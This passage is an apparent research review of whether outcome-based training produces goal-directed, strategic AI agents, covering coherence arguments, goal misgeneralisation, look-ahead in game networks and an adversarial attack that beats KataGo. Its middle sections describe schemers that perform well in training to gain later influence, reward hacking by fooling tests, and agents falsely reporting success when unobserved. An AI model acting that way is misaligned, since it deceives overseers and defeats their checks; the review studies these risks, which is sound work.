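Katja Grace (2021) replied that coherence can change how likely a behaviour is without making any behaviour impossible. She also argued that an agent can look coherent from outside and still have a reason to change. She imagines an assistant program that agrees to a gym membership at $5 a week, adds morning classes for another $2, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week for a membership that includes morning classes but can't be used in the morning. An observer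 could suppose that the program prefers exactly this sequence of purchases. But if it actually has separate preferences for better memberships and for money, and weighs them differently each time, it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change.

Grace describes three ways this pressure could act. An agent might notice the waste and correct itself, its makers or a selection process might correct it, or less wasteful agents might outcompete it. Outcome-based training works as a selection process. An agent that spends half an attempt undoing its earlier work will finish less often, just as a company that replaces its chief executive every few months, each with a different plan, gets less done than one that sticks to any one of those plans. Training should therefore reduce the conflict. Grace expects that the reformed agent would usually want much the same things as before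 and pursue them more forcefully.

She does not know how strong the pressure towards coherence is, and observes that humans have remained incoherent for hundreds of thousands of years. The arguments also may not apply to an agent that has tendencies to act but nothing resembling preferences. Coherence is also harder to judge than it looks. The forager that chose in circles between lizard, nut and grub wasted nothing, and training it to rank the three consistently would have left it hungrier.

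Grace gives the example of a creature that always values a red ball at 15 blue balls on Tuesdays and at 10 on other days. The creature is perfectly coherent, so it has no internal reason to change. Similarly, an agent might want to repair a program in one episode and book a flight in the next. These goals never compete within an episode, so pressure against waste gives the agent no reason to merge them into one lasting goal. Kokotajlo notes that an agent whose goals depend on context could often serve them all better by compromising between them. But it would have a motive to do this only if it cared about its other goals while pursuing the present one.

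### Many motives and trained habits

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he disputes the assumption that a trained model has a single goal. He rejects the prediction that training on many tasks will inevitably make AI seek power, because power helps with all of them. He thinks this prediction mistakes a vague argument about incentives for a proof, and that people who don't build AI systems underestimate how often such tidy arguments turn out wrong.

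Amodei objects in particular to the idea that a model fixes on a single narrow goal and pursues it in a clean, consequentialist way. He says Anthropic's researchers have found something much more complicated. A model picks up many humanlike motives and characters from human writing during pretraining. Later training mostly selects among these characters and does not install a new goal. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) sets out this view in detail. Amodei adds that training can also teach a model how to carry out its tasks, so it need not work out every method from its goal.

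However, he accepts much of the stepwise argument. He writes that models' long-term coherence increases as they become more capable, because longer tasks require it. He also expects some of models' strange behaviours to be focused and persistent. A character absorbed from fiction could be power-hungry or overzealous without having calculated that power would be useful. His objection is therefore strong against the claim that reward produces a single goal, but much weaker against the claim that models will be persistent, since persistence could come from a character as easily as from a plan.

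The writer Kaj Sotala makes this position more precise by contrasting two kinds of programming agent. A consequentialist agent asks which actions would make it most probable that the software gets written. If it is capable enough, it will notice that seizing more computers is one of them. An agent with what he calls shaped cognition has been trained to do the sorts of things that produce good code, and doesn't ask that question. It might find no flaw in the argument for seizing computers yet feel no pull to act on it, just as most people wouldn't try to take over the world even if they heard a sound argument for doing so.

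This adds a third possibility to Byrnes's choice between search and imitation. An agent can form habits from its own past successes, without copying a person or looking for whatever would best reach the goal. Sotala draws his evidence from human behaviour. He says that in most established fields, working everything out from its consequences is error-prone and typical of beginners, while experts see the right move and make it. Most people also run their lives by doing what others do, and often do better than they would by reasoning from first principles. He thinks that present language models work mainly like this and that their developers may have considerable freedom to keep them that way.

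Sotala accepts that people use consequentialist reasoning as well as habit, and that nobody could have reached the Moon by habit alone. He thinks the two are mixed, because habits determine which plans a person considers, and following a habit involves small calculations. He says his argument is too weak to justify the risk of building very advanced AI.

The comparison with experts is most convincing for work that resembles the training tasks. A chess master or an experienced nurse has seen how thousands of similar cases ended, and outcome-based training provides the same kind of experience. An expert who meets an unfamiliar case has to slow down and think about consequences like anyone else. An agent with shaped cognition could therefore be very persistent at familiar kinds of work, since carrying on after a failure can itself be a habit. It would be weaker at the part of strategic behaviour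 that long, unusual tasks require, which is finding a means that nobody had rewarded before.

Defenders of the consequentialist picture reply that Sotala's evidence that many people plan badly isn't informative, because people can fail or do averagely well for any number of reasons. They would look instead at settings with fierce competition, no fixed limits on time or resources, and enormous differences between the winners and everyone else. There, they argue, a rival who searches for whatever works will sooner or later beat one who does what usually works. Even if a developer built a powerful agent out of trained habits, someone else could build a stronger one without that restriction. Byrnes adds in his post that an AI that goes far beyond what people have already done has nobody to imitate, and he thinks only consequentialism could take it there.

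This reply is persuasive about which agents would win an unrestricted contest, but training runs are rarely unrestricted. Developers choose the tasks, limit their length and score them one at a time, so an agent that seizes extra computers to repair a small program wastes effort. The two sides are also partly answering different questions. Sotala asks what present methods produce by default, and his critics grant that these methods may not produce consequentialists for a while. The rest of the dispute depends on how open-ended the tasks become and whether competition between companies leads them to reward any method that works.

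### Three goals behind one score

Even if long tasks do favour goal pursuit, they could produce three kinds of agent, which discussions of trained agents often conflate. One pursues its assigned goal until the episode ends. Another pursues reward and treats the assigned goal only as a means to it. A third holds a goal of its own across episodes. Only the third fully meets the definition of strategic behaviour as serving one's own longer-range goals.

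The AI safety researchers Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioural selection model, which helps explain why training may not distinguish between such agents. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a later post by one of them, restates it. The model starts from cognitive patterns, which are parts of a system's processing that influence its actions. If an action completes the task and earns a reward, training strengthens the pattern behind the action, so the pattern still influences the system when people use it. The model therefore predicts that the patterns most likely to survive are those whose actions during training do most to bring about their survival.

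Very different patterns can pass this test. Fitness-seekers want something that leads to survival, such as reward, as an end in itself. Schemers have some other long-term goal and perform well in training to gain influence later. Kludges pursue a mixture of things that happened to lead to reward, such as writing the expected test answers into a program or flattering the user. If each has become as good as possible at getting selected, they will all behave alike during training and score equally, so selection by score cannot favour any one of them.

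They can behave very differently afterwards. The table simplifies the case of an agent that repairs programs.

| What the agent pursues | In training, with sound tests | In use, when nobody would notice a false report of success | After the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assigned goal | Repairs the program | Repairs the program | Stops |
| Reward | Repairs the program | May make the false report | Acts only if it expects more scoring |
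| Its own lasting goal | Repairs the program | Does whichever serves its goal | Continues to pursue its goal |

The scores in the first column are equal only because the tests are sound. Poor tests allow reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Suppose two agents can each repair 60% of programs honestly, and 5% of the tasks have tests that an agent can fool every time. An agent that fools these tests whenever it can will score 62%, and training will favour it over one that never does, unless the tests are improved.

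Kokotajlo's main argument for expecting agents to pursue reward is that an agent that wants anything else will sometimes score less in training than it could, and each time this happens, training pushes it towards caring about the score. He also gives reasons for doubt. These occasions may be too rare to matter in a training run of limited length. Most people do not devote themselves to whatever stimulates their brain's reward system, although heroin addicts come close. Developers could also test for reward-seeking by setting traps that give an agent a high score for doing something plainly forbidden.

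The forecasters disagreed considerably about which goals would feature prominently in Agent-3. Kokotajlo gave reward-seeking a 50% chance, while two fellow forecasters gave it 5% and 20%. For substitutes such as curiosity or a desire for resources, the three gave 50%, 80% and 50%. They agreed most about goals that depend on the situation, giving these 80% to 90%. An agent with such goals might follow its written principles where these are explicit and do whatever scores well everywhere else.

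Long tasks do least to explain why an agent would have a goal that lasts across episodes. Training can favour an agent that keeps to one goal throughout an episode, but nothing that happens after the episode is scored affects the update. Training may even slightly penalise further aims, because thinking about them takes time from the task. Kokotajlo makes this point about an agent that stops to consider whether its work is good for humanity. A schemer can keep the penalty small by thinking about its own goal only when it has a chance to act on it, so training might never remove such a goal if it arose in some other way.

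Humans are a parallel to agents that did equally well under selection and then diverged. People differ in how much they want status or children, how curious they are and how readily they take risks. *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* suggests that selection favoured each of these inclinations in some part of the ancestral population. In modern environments, these inclinations lead one person to start companies, another to spend a lifetime in research and a third to plan for a family.

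The same post acknowledges that the model leaves out reflection, which is a large gap. Agents may come to think about their own motives and change them, and the post says this might be the main source of what AI systems want. Much of human motivation comes from culture and not directly from selection on ancestors, and the post predicts something similar once AI systems can stay coherent long enough to influence one another. At present they tend to lose coherence in very long contexts, where their errors accumulate. But an agent that kept notes, shared them with other copies and revised its aims over months could arrive at a lasting goal that no reward had favoured.

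## What agents keep from imitating people

A language model learns its first behaviours in pretraining, by imitating people. Developers usually then use supervised fine-tuning to make it imitate a smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to users' questions. Outcome-based training comes after that, and it selects among behaviours the model has already learned. This order raises an objection to the argument's third premise. If the available behaviours are all human ones, reward may favour the most diligent of them and still leave an agent with many of the habits that keep people from reaching their goals.

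Human text is not a representative sample of human conduct, which weakens the objection. People write manuals about how to do a job properly but seldom describe the time they spend avoiding it. Anna Salamon's list of eight things that people fail to do is on a public website, so it is probably in the training text of many models. A model that imitates the behavior described in good advice could be more strategic than most of the people who give it.

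### Why reward can't strengthen what never happens

GRPO reinforces only what the model did in its own attempts, so an action that appears in none of them isn't directly reinforced. Suppose an agent could rescue many failing projects by stopping to ask whether its whole approach is wrong, but the starting model does this in only one attempt out of 10,000. A training run of 100,000 attempts would contain about ten examples, and some of those would fail anyway. Training would reinforce the familiar approach thousands of times, because it often works. The probabilities of the possible next actions add up to 1, so making the familiar actions more likely tends to make the rare one less likely.

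A language model gives almost every sequence of words some probability, so an action it "never" takes is one it takes too rarely to be reinforced within the length of the training run. The same weights produce all of the model's actions, so reinforcing one can make similar ones more likely. Experiments are needed to find out how rare is too rare, and how much reinforcing one action affects others.

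### The key and the hammer

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) describes such an experiment, designed to test whether outcome-based training makes agents stubborn. An agent that has opened thousands of chests with a key might keep turning it in a broken lock because the key earned most of its rewards, or it might learn to change tools at the right moment because that earns rewards too. Nobody knows exactly how strongly an ordinary language model's pretraining favoured the key, so the researchers trained small models from scratch on text they had generated themselves.

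In the puzzle, one to three obstacles block the exit from a room, and two tools lie beside each obstacle. The agent earns a reward of 1 if it gets out within a limited number of moves. A locked chest, for example, comes with a key and a hammer. Normally the key works 80% of the time and the hammer never works. In some games the chest is changed so that the hammer works and the key never does. The agent sees "nothing" after every failure, so it can't tell bad luck from a changed chest.

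An ideal agent would work out the odds. If a share *ν* of chests has changed, the probability that this one has changed, after *k* failures of the key, is

*π*(*k*) = *ν* / [*ν* + (1 − *ν*) × 0.2^*k*].

With *ν* at 5%, *π* is 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. When the agent has one try left, the hammer will work with probability *π* and the key with probability 0.8 × (1 − *π*), so it should switch to the hammer once *π* exceeds about 44%. It should therefore try the key twice and then the hammer.

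Each model learned from 9 million games by a scripted player that hedged, switching tools with probability *π*(*k*) after *k* failures. After two failures, the player picked up the hammer 57% of the time, although it would have won more often by always picking it up then. The researchers measured a model's tendency to switch as the hammer's share of the total probability the model gave to the two tools. They then trained the models with a version of GRPO and measured it again.

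| Share of chests that change | Failures so far | Ideal belief that this chest has changed | Willingness to switch before GRPO | Willingness to switch after GRPO | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 21% | 22% | 10% | Key |
| 5% | 2 | 57% | 56% | 77% | Hammer |
| 30% | 1 | 68% | 67% | 84% | Hammer |

Before GRPO, the models copied the player's hedging almost exactly. Afterwards they were more decisive than the player, keeping to the key when that was the better bet and dropping it when it wasn't. Training closed between 74% and 95% of the gap in reward between the starting models and a perfect player. The models' probabilities no longer matched the true odds, since the reward depended only on choosing well. The increase in decisiveness supports the third premise on a very small scale.

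But training often failed to teach switching when the researchers made timely switches rare in the text. They mixed in games by a second player, who kept trying the key until it had failed four times, too late for switching to matter. When the text contained a switch in one of every 23 decisions after two failures, models learned to switch in 21 of 30 training runs. When the rate was one in 232 or lower, they learned to switch in none of 90 runs. Training even cut the small probability these models had given to the hammer by a quarter to a half.

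Of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch tools for none of the nine obstacles tested, 53 for all nine, and only 19 for some. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on a particular obstacle during training, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. It seems to have learned a general habit of trying the other tool after a failure.

The number of groups that contained at least one successful switch predicted which runs would learn. If a single attempt switches and wins with probability *q*, a group of *N* attempts contains at least one successful switch with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*. Adding these probabilities over all the groups gives the expected number of successful groups. A run with an expected number of about 10 had a 10% chance of learning to switch, a run with about 35 had a 50% chance, and a run with about 80 had a 90% chance.

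The number of attempts was a worse guide to whether a run would learn to switch. A budget of 102,400 attempts makes 400 groups of 256. If 5% of chests have changed, the agent can discover that the hammer works in only about 20 of those groups, however many attempts in them succeed. One run in ten learned to switch with groups of this size, compared with nine in ten with groups of 4 or 16. When the researchers showed the same 400 problems eight times each, all ten runs learned to switch. More training also helped runs learn the switch that appeared in one of 232 decisions, with 15 of 20 succeeding at four to eight times the original budget.

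Given these results, the objection is a matter of degree. An inherited habit can block a better one, but how much it does so depends on how rare the better habit is and how long training lasts. For long tasks, overcoming the inherited habit could take a very large number of tokens. If an agent questions its whole approach and succeeds in one attempt out of 10,000, it needs about 350,000 attempts to collect 35 successes in separate groups. At Toby Ord's rough figure of a million tokens per attempt, that is 350 billion tokens.

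The threshold of 35 may well be different for real agents. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues used models with at most 85 million weights, a vocabulary of 108 words and games that lasted a few moves. They also tested Olmo 3, a much larger public model, and found that its later training stages had made it more likely to switch after one failure. But Olmo 3 won only 60% of the ordinary games, mostly because it gave invalid commands, so they could not repeat the training experiment with it.

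### New abilities or more reliable ones

Research on mathematics and programming has raised the same issue. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yang Yue and colleagues conclude that the starting model could already produce the reasoning that a trained model uses. Training improves the first answer, but it rarely leads to a solution that the starting model could not have reached in many tries. They also find that training often narrows the range of problems the model can solve.

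A model can get better at solving problems on the first try while the range of problems it can solve narrows. Suppose a model starts with a 2% chance of solving each of 100 problems on any one try. It will solve about 2 of them on the first try, but about 87 if it has 100 tries at each. If training then makes it certain to solve 50 of the problems and unable to solve the others, it will solve 50 whether it has one try at each or 100.

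Yue and colleagues tested six popular reinforcement learning algorithms and found that none came close to making full use of the starting model's abilities. Distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's output, introduced new patterns of reasoning. On this evidence, imitation extends a model's abilities, while reward makes the model more reliable at using those it already has.

Later work disputes that this limit is fixed. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that training can take a model beyond its starting abilities if the problems follow a planned order, or curriculum. The chest experiment suggests why such measures might work, since in one run an agent that had seemed unable to discover the hammer did so once it had enough chances to see the hammer work. A good start still helps. *Reasoning Like an Economist* (2025)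 reports that outcome-based training on economic problems did not fully converge without supervised fine-tuning first.

Who is right may not matter much for the comparison with people. Someone who goes from checking their progress one day in ten to checking it every day has become far more strategic without gaining a new ability. People already do most of the things on Salamon's list some of the time, so training that only made a model do them reliably could still produce an agent more consistent than the people it imitated. The limit matters more for finding ways to reach a goal that hardly anyone has written about.

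### Which human biases survive

Training could also make agents show human biases more consistently. The best test would follow the same model through each stage of its training, but most studies compare different models.

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, offered the same choices between gambles to 20 language models and 360 people in the United States. They varied the order of the two options and whether the outcomes were described as gains or losses. Neither change should affect someone who wants only the highest average payoff. They then measured how closely each set of choices correlated with those of such an ideal agent, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none. Leading reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, scored between 0.86 and 1, while conversational models scored below 0.5. People scored only 0.14, probably because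 the gambles were of a kind that leads people to depart from the ideal.

The order of the options and whether they were worded as gains or losses had little effect on the leading reasoning models. Both strongly affected the conversational models, which were even more sensitive to the wording than people were. Imitating the average person would not produce this greater sensitivity, so a model's humanlike bias may have a cause other than imitation.

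To test whether reinforcement learning explains the reasoning models' steadiness, Ge and colleagues used Olmo 3, whose developers publish the model as it stood after each training stage. They found no systematic effect of the reinforcement learning stage, and suggest that supervised fine-tuning may have caused most of the difference between the two kinds of model. If they are right, the models learned to choose more rationally by imitating examples of careful reasoning, which weakens such results as evidence of what outcome rewards do.

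Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, found no such improvement in workplace decisions. The study used 30 short management scenarios covering six biases. Each scenario had two versions, one with an added detail that should make no difference, such as an irrelevant number. Seven models from four families answered each version ten times. The reasoning models were no less biased than similar models that answered without reasoning. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible shift, the added detail moved the reasoning models' answers by 0.03 more on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Bias also did not reliably fall when a model reasoned for longer.

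Anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate, was the only bias that appeared in the same direction as in people. Asking the model to restate every number before answering reduced anchoring in all five scenarios that tested it, although five are too few to be sure. All seven models leaned the opposite way from people on framing, loss aversion, confirmation bias and escalation of commitment, but only the framing reversal was statistically reliable.

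Escalation of commitment, the tendency to put more into a failing project because one has already invested in it, matters most for long plans. If larger tests confirm the reversal, these models may abandon projects because they have already invested in them, which is no more sensible than continuing for that reason.

The two studies' results may differ because they used different problems. A model can calculate the average payoff of a gamble with stated odds, and training in mathematics should help with that, but a management dilemma usually offers nothing to calculate. Kraishan cites earlier work by Knipper and colleagues in which two reasoning models resisted framing better than other models but did not clearly improve on other biases. For two of the four families, Kraishan also compared a single model with its reasoning switched on and off. That comparison tests the effect of thinking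 longer and provides little evidence about the effect of training.

Olmo 3's tendency to repeat the same arbitrary choice did grow at every stage of training. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, asked the model for choices such as a random butterfly, 30 times per question, and counted it as biased if it gave the same answer at least 20 times. It was biased on 17.8% of questions after pretraining, 35.8% after supervised fine-tuning, 46.2% after training on preferences between answers, and 51.5% after reinforcement learning. Most of the increase came from answers that changed when the researchers put the same question in a different everyday setting. Answers that stayed the same rose only from 9.8% to 12.6%, so the most stable preferences were largely in place after pretraining.

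Few people would name the monarch 20 times if asked repeatedly for a random butterfly, so this is not a familiar human bias. This kind of consistency could affect strategic behaviour, because an agent that keeps returning to the same answer is worse at trying different methods.

### When agents choose their own goals

In all these tests, the researchers set the problem. Two other studies left the choice of goal to the models.

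Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, gave models a game in which an apprentice alchemist learns to brew six potions. On each of 144 turns, the player chooses a potion, picks two or four ingredients in order, and finds out whether the recipe was right. Knowing some recipes helps the player work out others. The game ends with a surprise test on all the potions, but players receive no extra reward for having learned them.

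The 175 people who played the game explored it gradually and differed widely in the potions they pursued. The researchers compared them with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3 32B and Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments. Most of these models either found one recipe and kept using it or did surprisingly badly, and repeated runs of the same model were very similar. Asking models to reason step by step or to answer like a human participant had only a limited effect.

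Brewing the same potion over and over can be strategic, since it is the best policy until the surprise test for a player who wants as many successful brews as possible. The people seem to have wanted something else as well, such as to know all the recipes. The models that repeated one recipe were very consistent, but did little to learn anything they did not immediately need. Faithful imitators of people would have explored more, so the study is also evidence against the idea that agents simply inherit human habits.

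In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology left agents on a simulated island with no task. Thirteen agents running Claude Opus 4.7 spent 30 hours there, each on its own copy of the island. The first message to each agent was "Begin", and a program prompted the agent to continue whenever it stopped. Every hour, the program cleared the agent's working context and reset the island, but the agent kept its notes.

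A file in the agents' workspace described them as curious, easily bored, and interested in exploring and learning, so some of their inventiveness may have come from following that description. The researchers ran five more agents without the file, and with shorter instructions, to see how much depended on it. The findings described here come from the thirteen agents that had the file.

The agents climbed hills, built towers, bowled with a rock and tested the island's physics. One agent failed to reach the Spire, the highest point, in its first hour, but got there in the next after discovering that it could use the rock as a step. Six agents found that a block flies much higher when thrown in mid-jump, which the designers had not known. After 30 hours, the agents did better than newcomers on three of four tasks the researchers then set. In one, they put an average of 10.3 objects on the Spire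 in an hour, compared with 3.5 for newcomers.

The agents' notes preserved mistakes as well. One agent drew a different figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive sessions but never learned to jump onto a raised platform and never stood on one. Another had noted, wrongly, that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them, and it built taller towers after the researchers deleted this belief. Both agents are a little like the woman who used a language app for three years without trying to hold a conversation.

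These agents searched actively, unlike most of the models in the potion game, perhaps because they were told they were curious or because they could build on their earlier notes. They also returned to some goals for hours. But Cloos and colleagues describe the agents' goals as "held lightly" and pursued mostly for their own sake. Little in the runs suggests a single long-range aim, though people with 30 free hours on an island might not show one either.

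### Whether human habits would last

In the comments on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes argues that the human influence would fade if agents kept learning. He imagines millions of language models in a sealed box, inventing new sciences for the equivalent of thousands of years, as humanity has done. If they keep whichever new ideas seem right, their errors will accumulate, so he thinks they have to select ideas by their consequences. Over the centuries, more and more of what the models know would come from this selection, until the influence of pretraining was "diluted away".

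Byrnes doubts that current language models could do this. He thinks they can imitate a person before and after a month of studying a subject, but can't imitate the learning itself in a way that carries over to a subject nobody has invented yet. He also doesn't think notes are enough. He expects that a long line of capable adults, each working for an hour and leaving notes for the next, would fail to invent linear algebra, because nobody can absorb so many new concepts in an hour. The island agents made discoveries under much the same restriction, but a discovery such as a throwing technique can be explained in a few lines of notes.

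The chest experiment lends some support to the idea of dilution, because rewards replaced a habit that the models had copied. A strong penalty for moving away from the starting model did not prevent this and only raised the number of successful groups needed by about half. But the text had already contained examples of the better habit. Byrnes cites Yue and colleagues to support his view that today's models owe their abilities almost entirely to imitation. If he is right, dilution has hardly begun. Dilution would also be selective, since human habits that did not lower the score could survive.

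A contrary argument, from online discussions of long tasks, is that imitation gives agents too little to start with. According to this view, evolution gave people an instinctive grasp of how to pursue long-term goals, and everything they learn later builds on it. A language model has no such instinct and can't easily acquire one from text, because people rarely record a long project step by step. Agents would then be less strategic than people because they lack this instinct, not because they copy human weaknesses.

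The claim about text is plausible, since a published novel leaves out the abandoned drafts and the morning when the writer nearly gave up. The claim about evolution fits less well with the evidence that people often fail to follow their own long-range plans. The evolutionary models explain why people have drives for food and status, but they do not describe an inborn skill for planning over decades. If people mostly copy their plans from others, much of what they copy is also available in writing. Still, drives may help people persist. Hunger and ambition return without a reminder, whereas an agent whose context has been cleared has only its instructions and notes.

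Developers could also make up for a missing instinct by training agents on more long tasks, provided the agents sometimes succeed. If text supplies too little of that instinct, agents should do much worse on long tasks than their skill at short ones suggests, and the gap should shrink as developers add long tasks to training. If rewards are weakening what agents learned from people, the agents' mistakes should also become less human.

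## Habits and planning found in trained agents

An agent that plans several steps ahead and an agent with well-fitted habits can earn the same reward in training. To tell them apart, researchers either put the agent in a situation where planning and habit would lead to different actions, or examine its activations (the numbers a neural network computes between input and output) and change some of them to see whether its behaviour changes. Most of the clear results come from small networks that play games, because researchers can work out the best move and compare it with the network's move.

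### Agents that learned a substitute for the goal

Kokotajlo's example of the agent that headed for the corner of its maze instead of the cheese comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that in new surroundings an agent keeps its skills but uses them for something other than what earned it reward. They also trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a runner dodges obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent usually ran past it to the end. When they made the end wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there.

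The part of this agent that chose actions had learned to run right. The researchers had also trained a critic to estimate how good each position was, and its estimates were highest when the runner stood beside the wall. A visible coin made no clear difference to them.

An agent that runs right could be pursuing a goal or following a fixed routine. To tell which, Langosco and colleagues compare how probable its path would be if it were heading for some square with how probable it would be if it were following a rule with no goal. In a small grid, an agent that reliably found its way to the corner where the goal used to be was, by this test, over 99.9% likely to be goal-directed. The figure was about 7% for an agent that had memorised one route and got stuck when it started elsewhere. The calculation soon becomes impractical outside small grids, because it requires a list of every goal the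 agent might have.

In a third game, the agent developed something very like an intermediate drive. It earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The researchers then tested it with twice as many keys as chests. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying. Langosco and colleagues compare this with people's love of food, and suggest that keys were easier to learn about because the agent came across them more often than it earned reward.

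Small changes to training weakened some of these substitutes. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun levels made the agent much more likely to go to the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could find coins anywhere. In the maze, however, the agent kept using location as a guide until the researchers made the area where the cheese could appear quite large.

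Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, later looked inside one of these maze agents. They tested it in about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner, and it went to the cheese in about 71% of them. Three distances predicted its choice 82% of the time. One was the straight-line distance to the cheese, which mattered even when the walking distance was the same. A planner would consider only the walking distance, so seeing cheese nearby seems to have triggered the pursuit.

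The researchers also found 11 groups of activations that tracked the cheese. When they replaced these with activations from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, the agent's most probable move changed in 40% of mazes. When the replacements came from a maze with the cheese in the same place, that move changed in only 11%. Raising a single activation out of 32,768 often sent the agent to the matching part of the maze, though this didn't work for every location. The network therefore contains a target that researchers can partly move, along with habits that affect whether the agent goes there.

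### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, normally combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network that proposes moves, without the search. This network takes a single position as input and produces its output in one pass, so any look-ahead must happen inside it.

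A network could solve many chess puzzles by recognising a familiar pattern. To make that less likely, the researchers started with 900,000 puzzles and discarded those that a weaker version of the network could solve. They also discarded those that the full network got wrong, because they wouldn't have known which line of play to look for. About 22,500 were left. In each, the network had to find a move that worked because of what the network could play after the opponent replied.

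They then made a small change to each position, such as removing a piece, that strongly affected the full network's choice but barely affected the weaker one's. While the network processed the original position, they replaced its activations for one square with those from the changed position. If the network looks ahead, replacing the activations for the square where its own next move will land should have an unusually large effect, even though nothing is happening there yet. This replacement reduced the log-odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. Among squares with no special role in the puzzle, the most sensitive one gave an average reduction of 0.55, enough to lower a probability from 50% to about 37%.

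Two other findings also suggest that the network looks ahead. One component often carried information from the square of a future move back to the square of the present one, and blocking that single connection made the network much worse at some puzzles. A simple program could also predict from the network's activations, with 92% accuracy, the move it would make after the opponent's reply. Jenner and colleagues do not claim that the network looks ahead in every position. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that it can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and consider several lines of play, but that this varies greatly between positions.

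Looking ahead didn't always decide the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the same network would choose if it stopped after each of its 15 layers. They collected 8,648 difficult puzzles in which an earlier layer gave the winning move but the final output did not. For comparison, the network solved 23,601 puzzles chosen by the same criteria. The signs of look-ahead were present in the failures too. Most of the winning moves involved a sacrifice, and in 68% of cases the network played a quiet move instead.

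The network also has a part that predicts the result of the game, and in 97% of these failures that part rated the winning move above the one the network chose. The researchers traced many of the failures to a growing preference for safe play in the late layers. When they pushed the activations away from it, the network recovered the winning move in 71.7% of the puzzles. Safe play is usually a good habit, but in these rare positions it was wrong and overrode a correct calculation.

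The chess results are only indirect evidence about the effects of outcome reward. Leela's network learned to choose moves by copying the choices of Leela's search, and only the part that predicts results learned from how games ended. So the network may have acquired look-ahead mainly by imitating a planner.

### A plan without a built-in planner

Sokoban allows a closer test. The player pushes boxes onto marked squares but can't pull them, so pushing one into a corner can make a level impossible. In 2025 Thomas Bush and colleagues examined an agent that had learned the game by reinforcement learning, without a search procedure or a separate model of the game.

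Researchers trained simple models, called probes, on the activations of an agent that plays a box-pushing game. For each square of the board, the probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Together, these predictions formed routes across the board before the agent had moved. The agent extended these routes over successive rounds of calculation and changed them when they didn't work. When the researchers wrote a different route into the activations, the agent tended to follow it. Extra rounds of calculation before the first move also helped the agent solve more levels, which would be surprising if it were only matching each position to a stored response.

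This is the best evidence here that training on reward can produce planning. But the designers built the network to repeat its calculations before each move, which makes planning easier to learn. The agent also earned small rewards for individual boxes, so it did not learn from the final result alone.

### How to beat a superhuman Go program

KataGo plays Go better than any person. It learned by playing against itself, and it searches ahead before each move. In 2022 Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program specifically to beat it. That program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it is not a good Go player by ordinary standards.

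The rival's most effective method was to let KataGo build a ring of stones around one of the rival's groups, then slowly surround the ring. KataGo did nothing to save the ring until it was too late. It apparently evaluates whether stones are safe using a rule that works for nearly all shapes but fails for rings. Human experts learned to use the method without a computer's help. KataGo trained against versions of itself, which were unlikely to try such a strange attack, so it had seldom lost a game this way.

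Repairs have been only partly successful. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences by training a new attacker against each. The new attackers won 91% of games after KataGo had trained on hand-made examples of the trick, and 81% after nine rounds in which the defender and attackers took turns learning from each other. They won 78% against a program built on a different type of network. Most of the successful attacks were new versions of the ring.

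KataGo therefore combines strong play with crude local rules, and even its built-in search did not compensate where the rule fails. But the win rates come from opponents trained solely to find such a weakness, so they do not measure how often KataGo would go wrong against an ordinary player.

### What reward adds to planning in language models

The effect of reward on planning in language models is easiest to follow in a simplified task. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) treats planning as finding a path through a network of points joined by one-way links. The model is given a start and a destination and has to write out a valid route. Many planning problems can take this form. In Blocksworld, a standard puzzle about stacking blocks, each point is an arrangement of the blocks and each link is a legal move.

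They prove what a model learns if it imitates example routes perfectly and its next step depends only on where it is and where it is going. The probability that it goes from point *j* to point *k* on the way to target *i* becomes

*N*(*i*, *j*, *k*) / Σ *N*(*i*, *j*, *k*′),

where *N* counts how often the examples contain that step, and the sum covers every possible next point *k*′. If eight of ten examples go through one point and two go through another, the model will choose them 80% and 20% of the time. If the examples never pass through *j* on the way to *i*, the model's choice there could be anything. It may have seen routes from A to B and from B to C, but that doesn't teach it to get from A to C.

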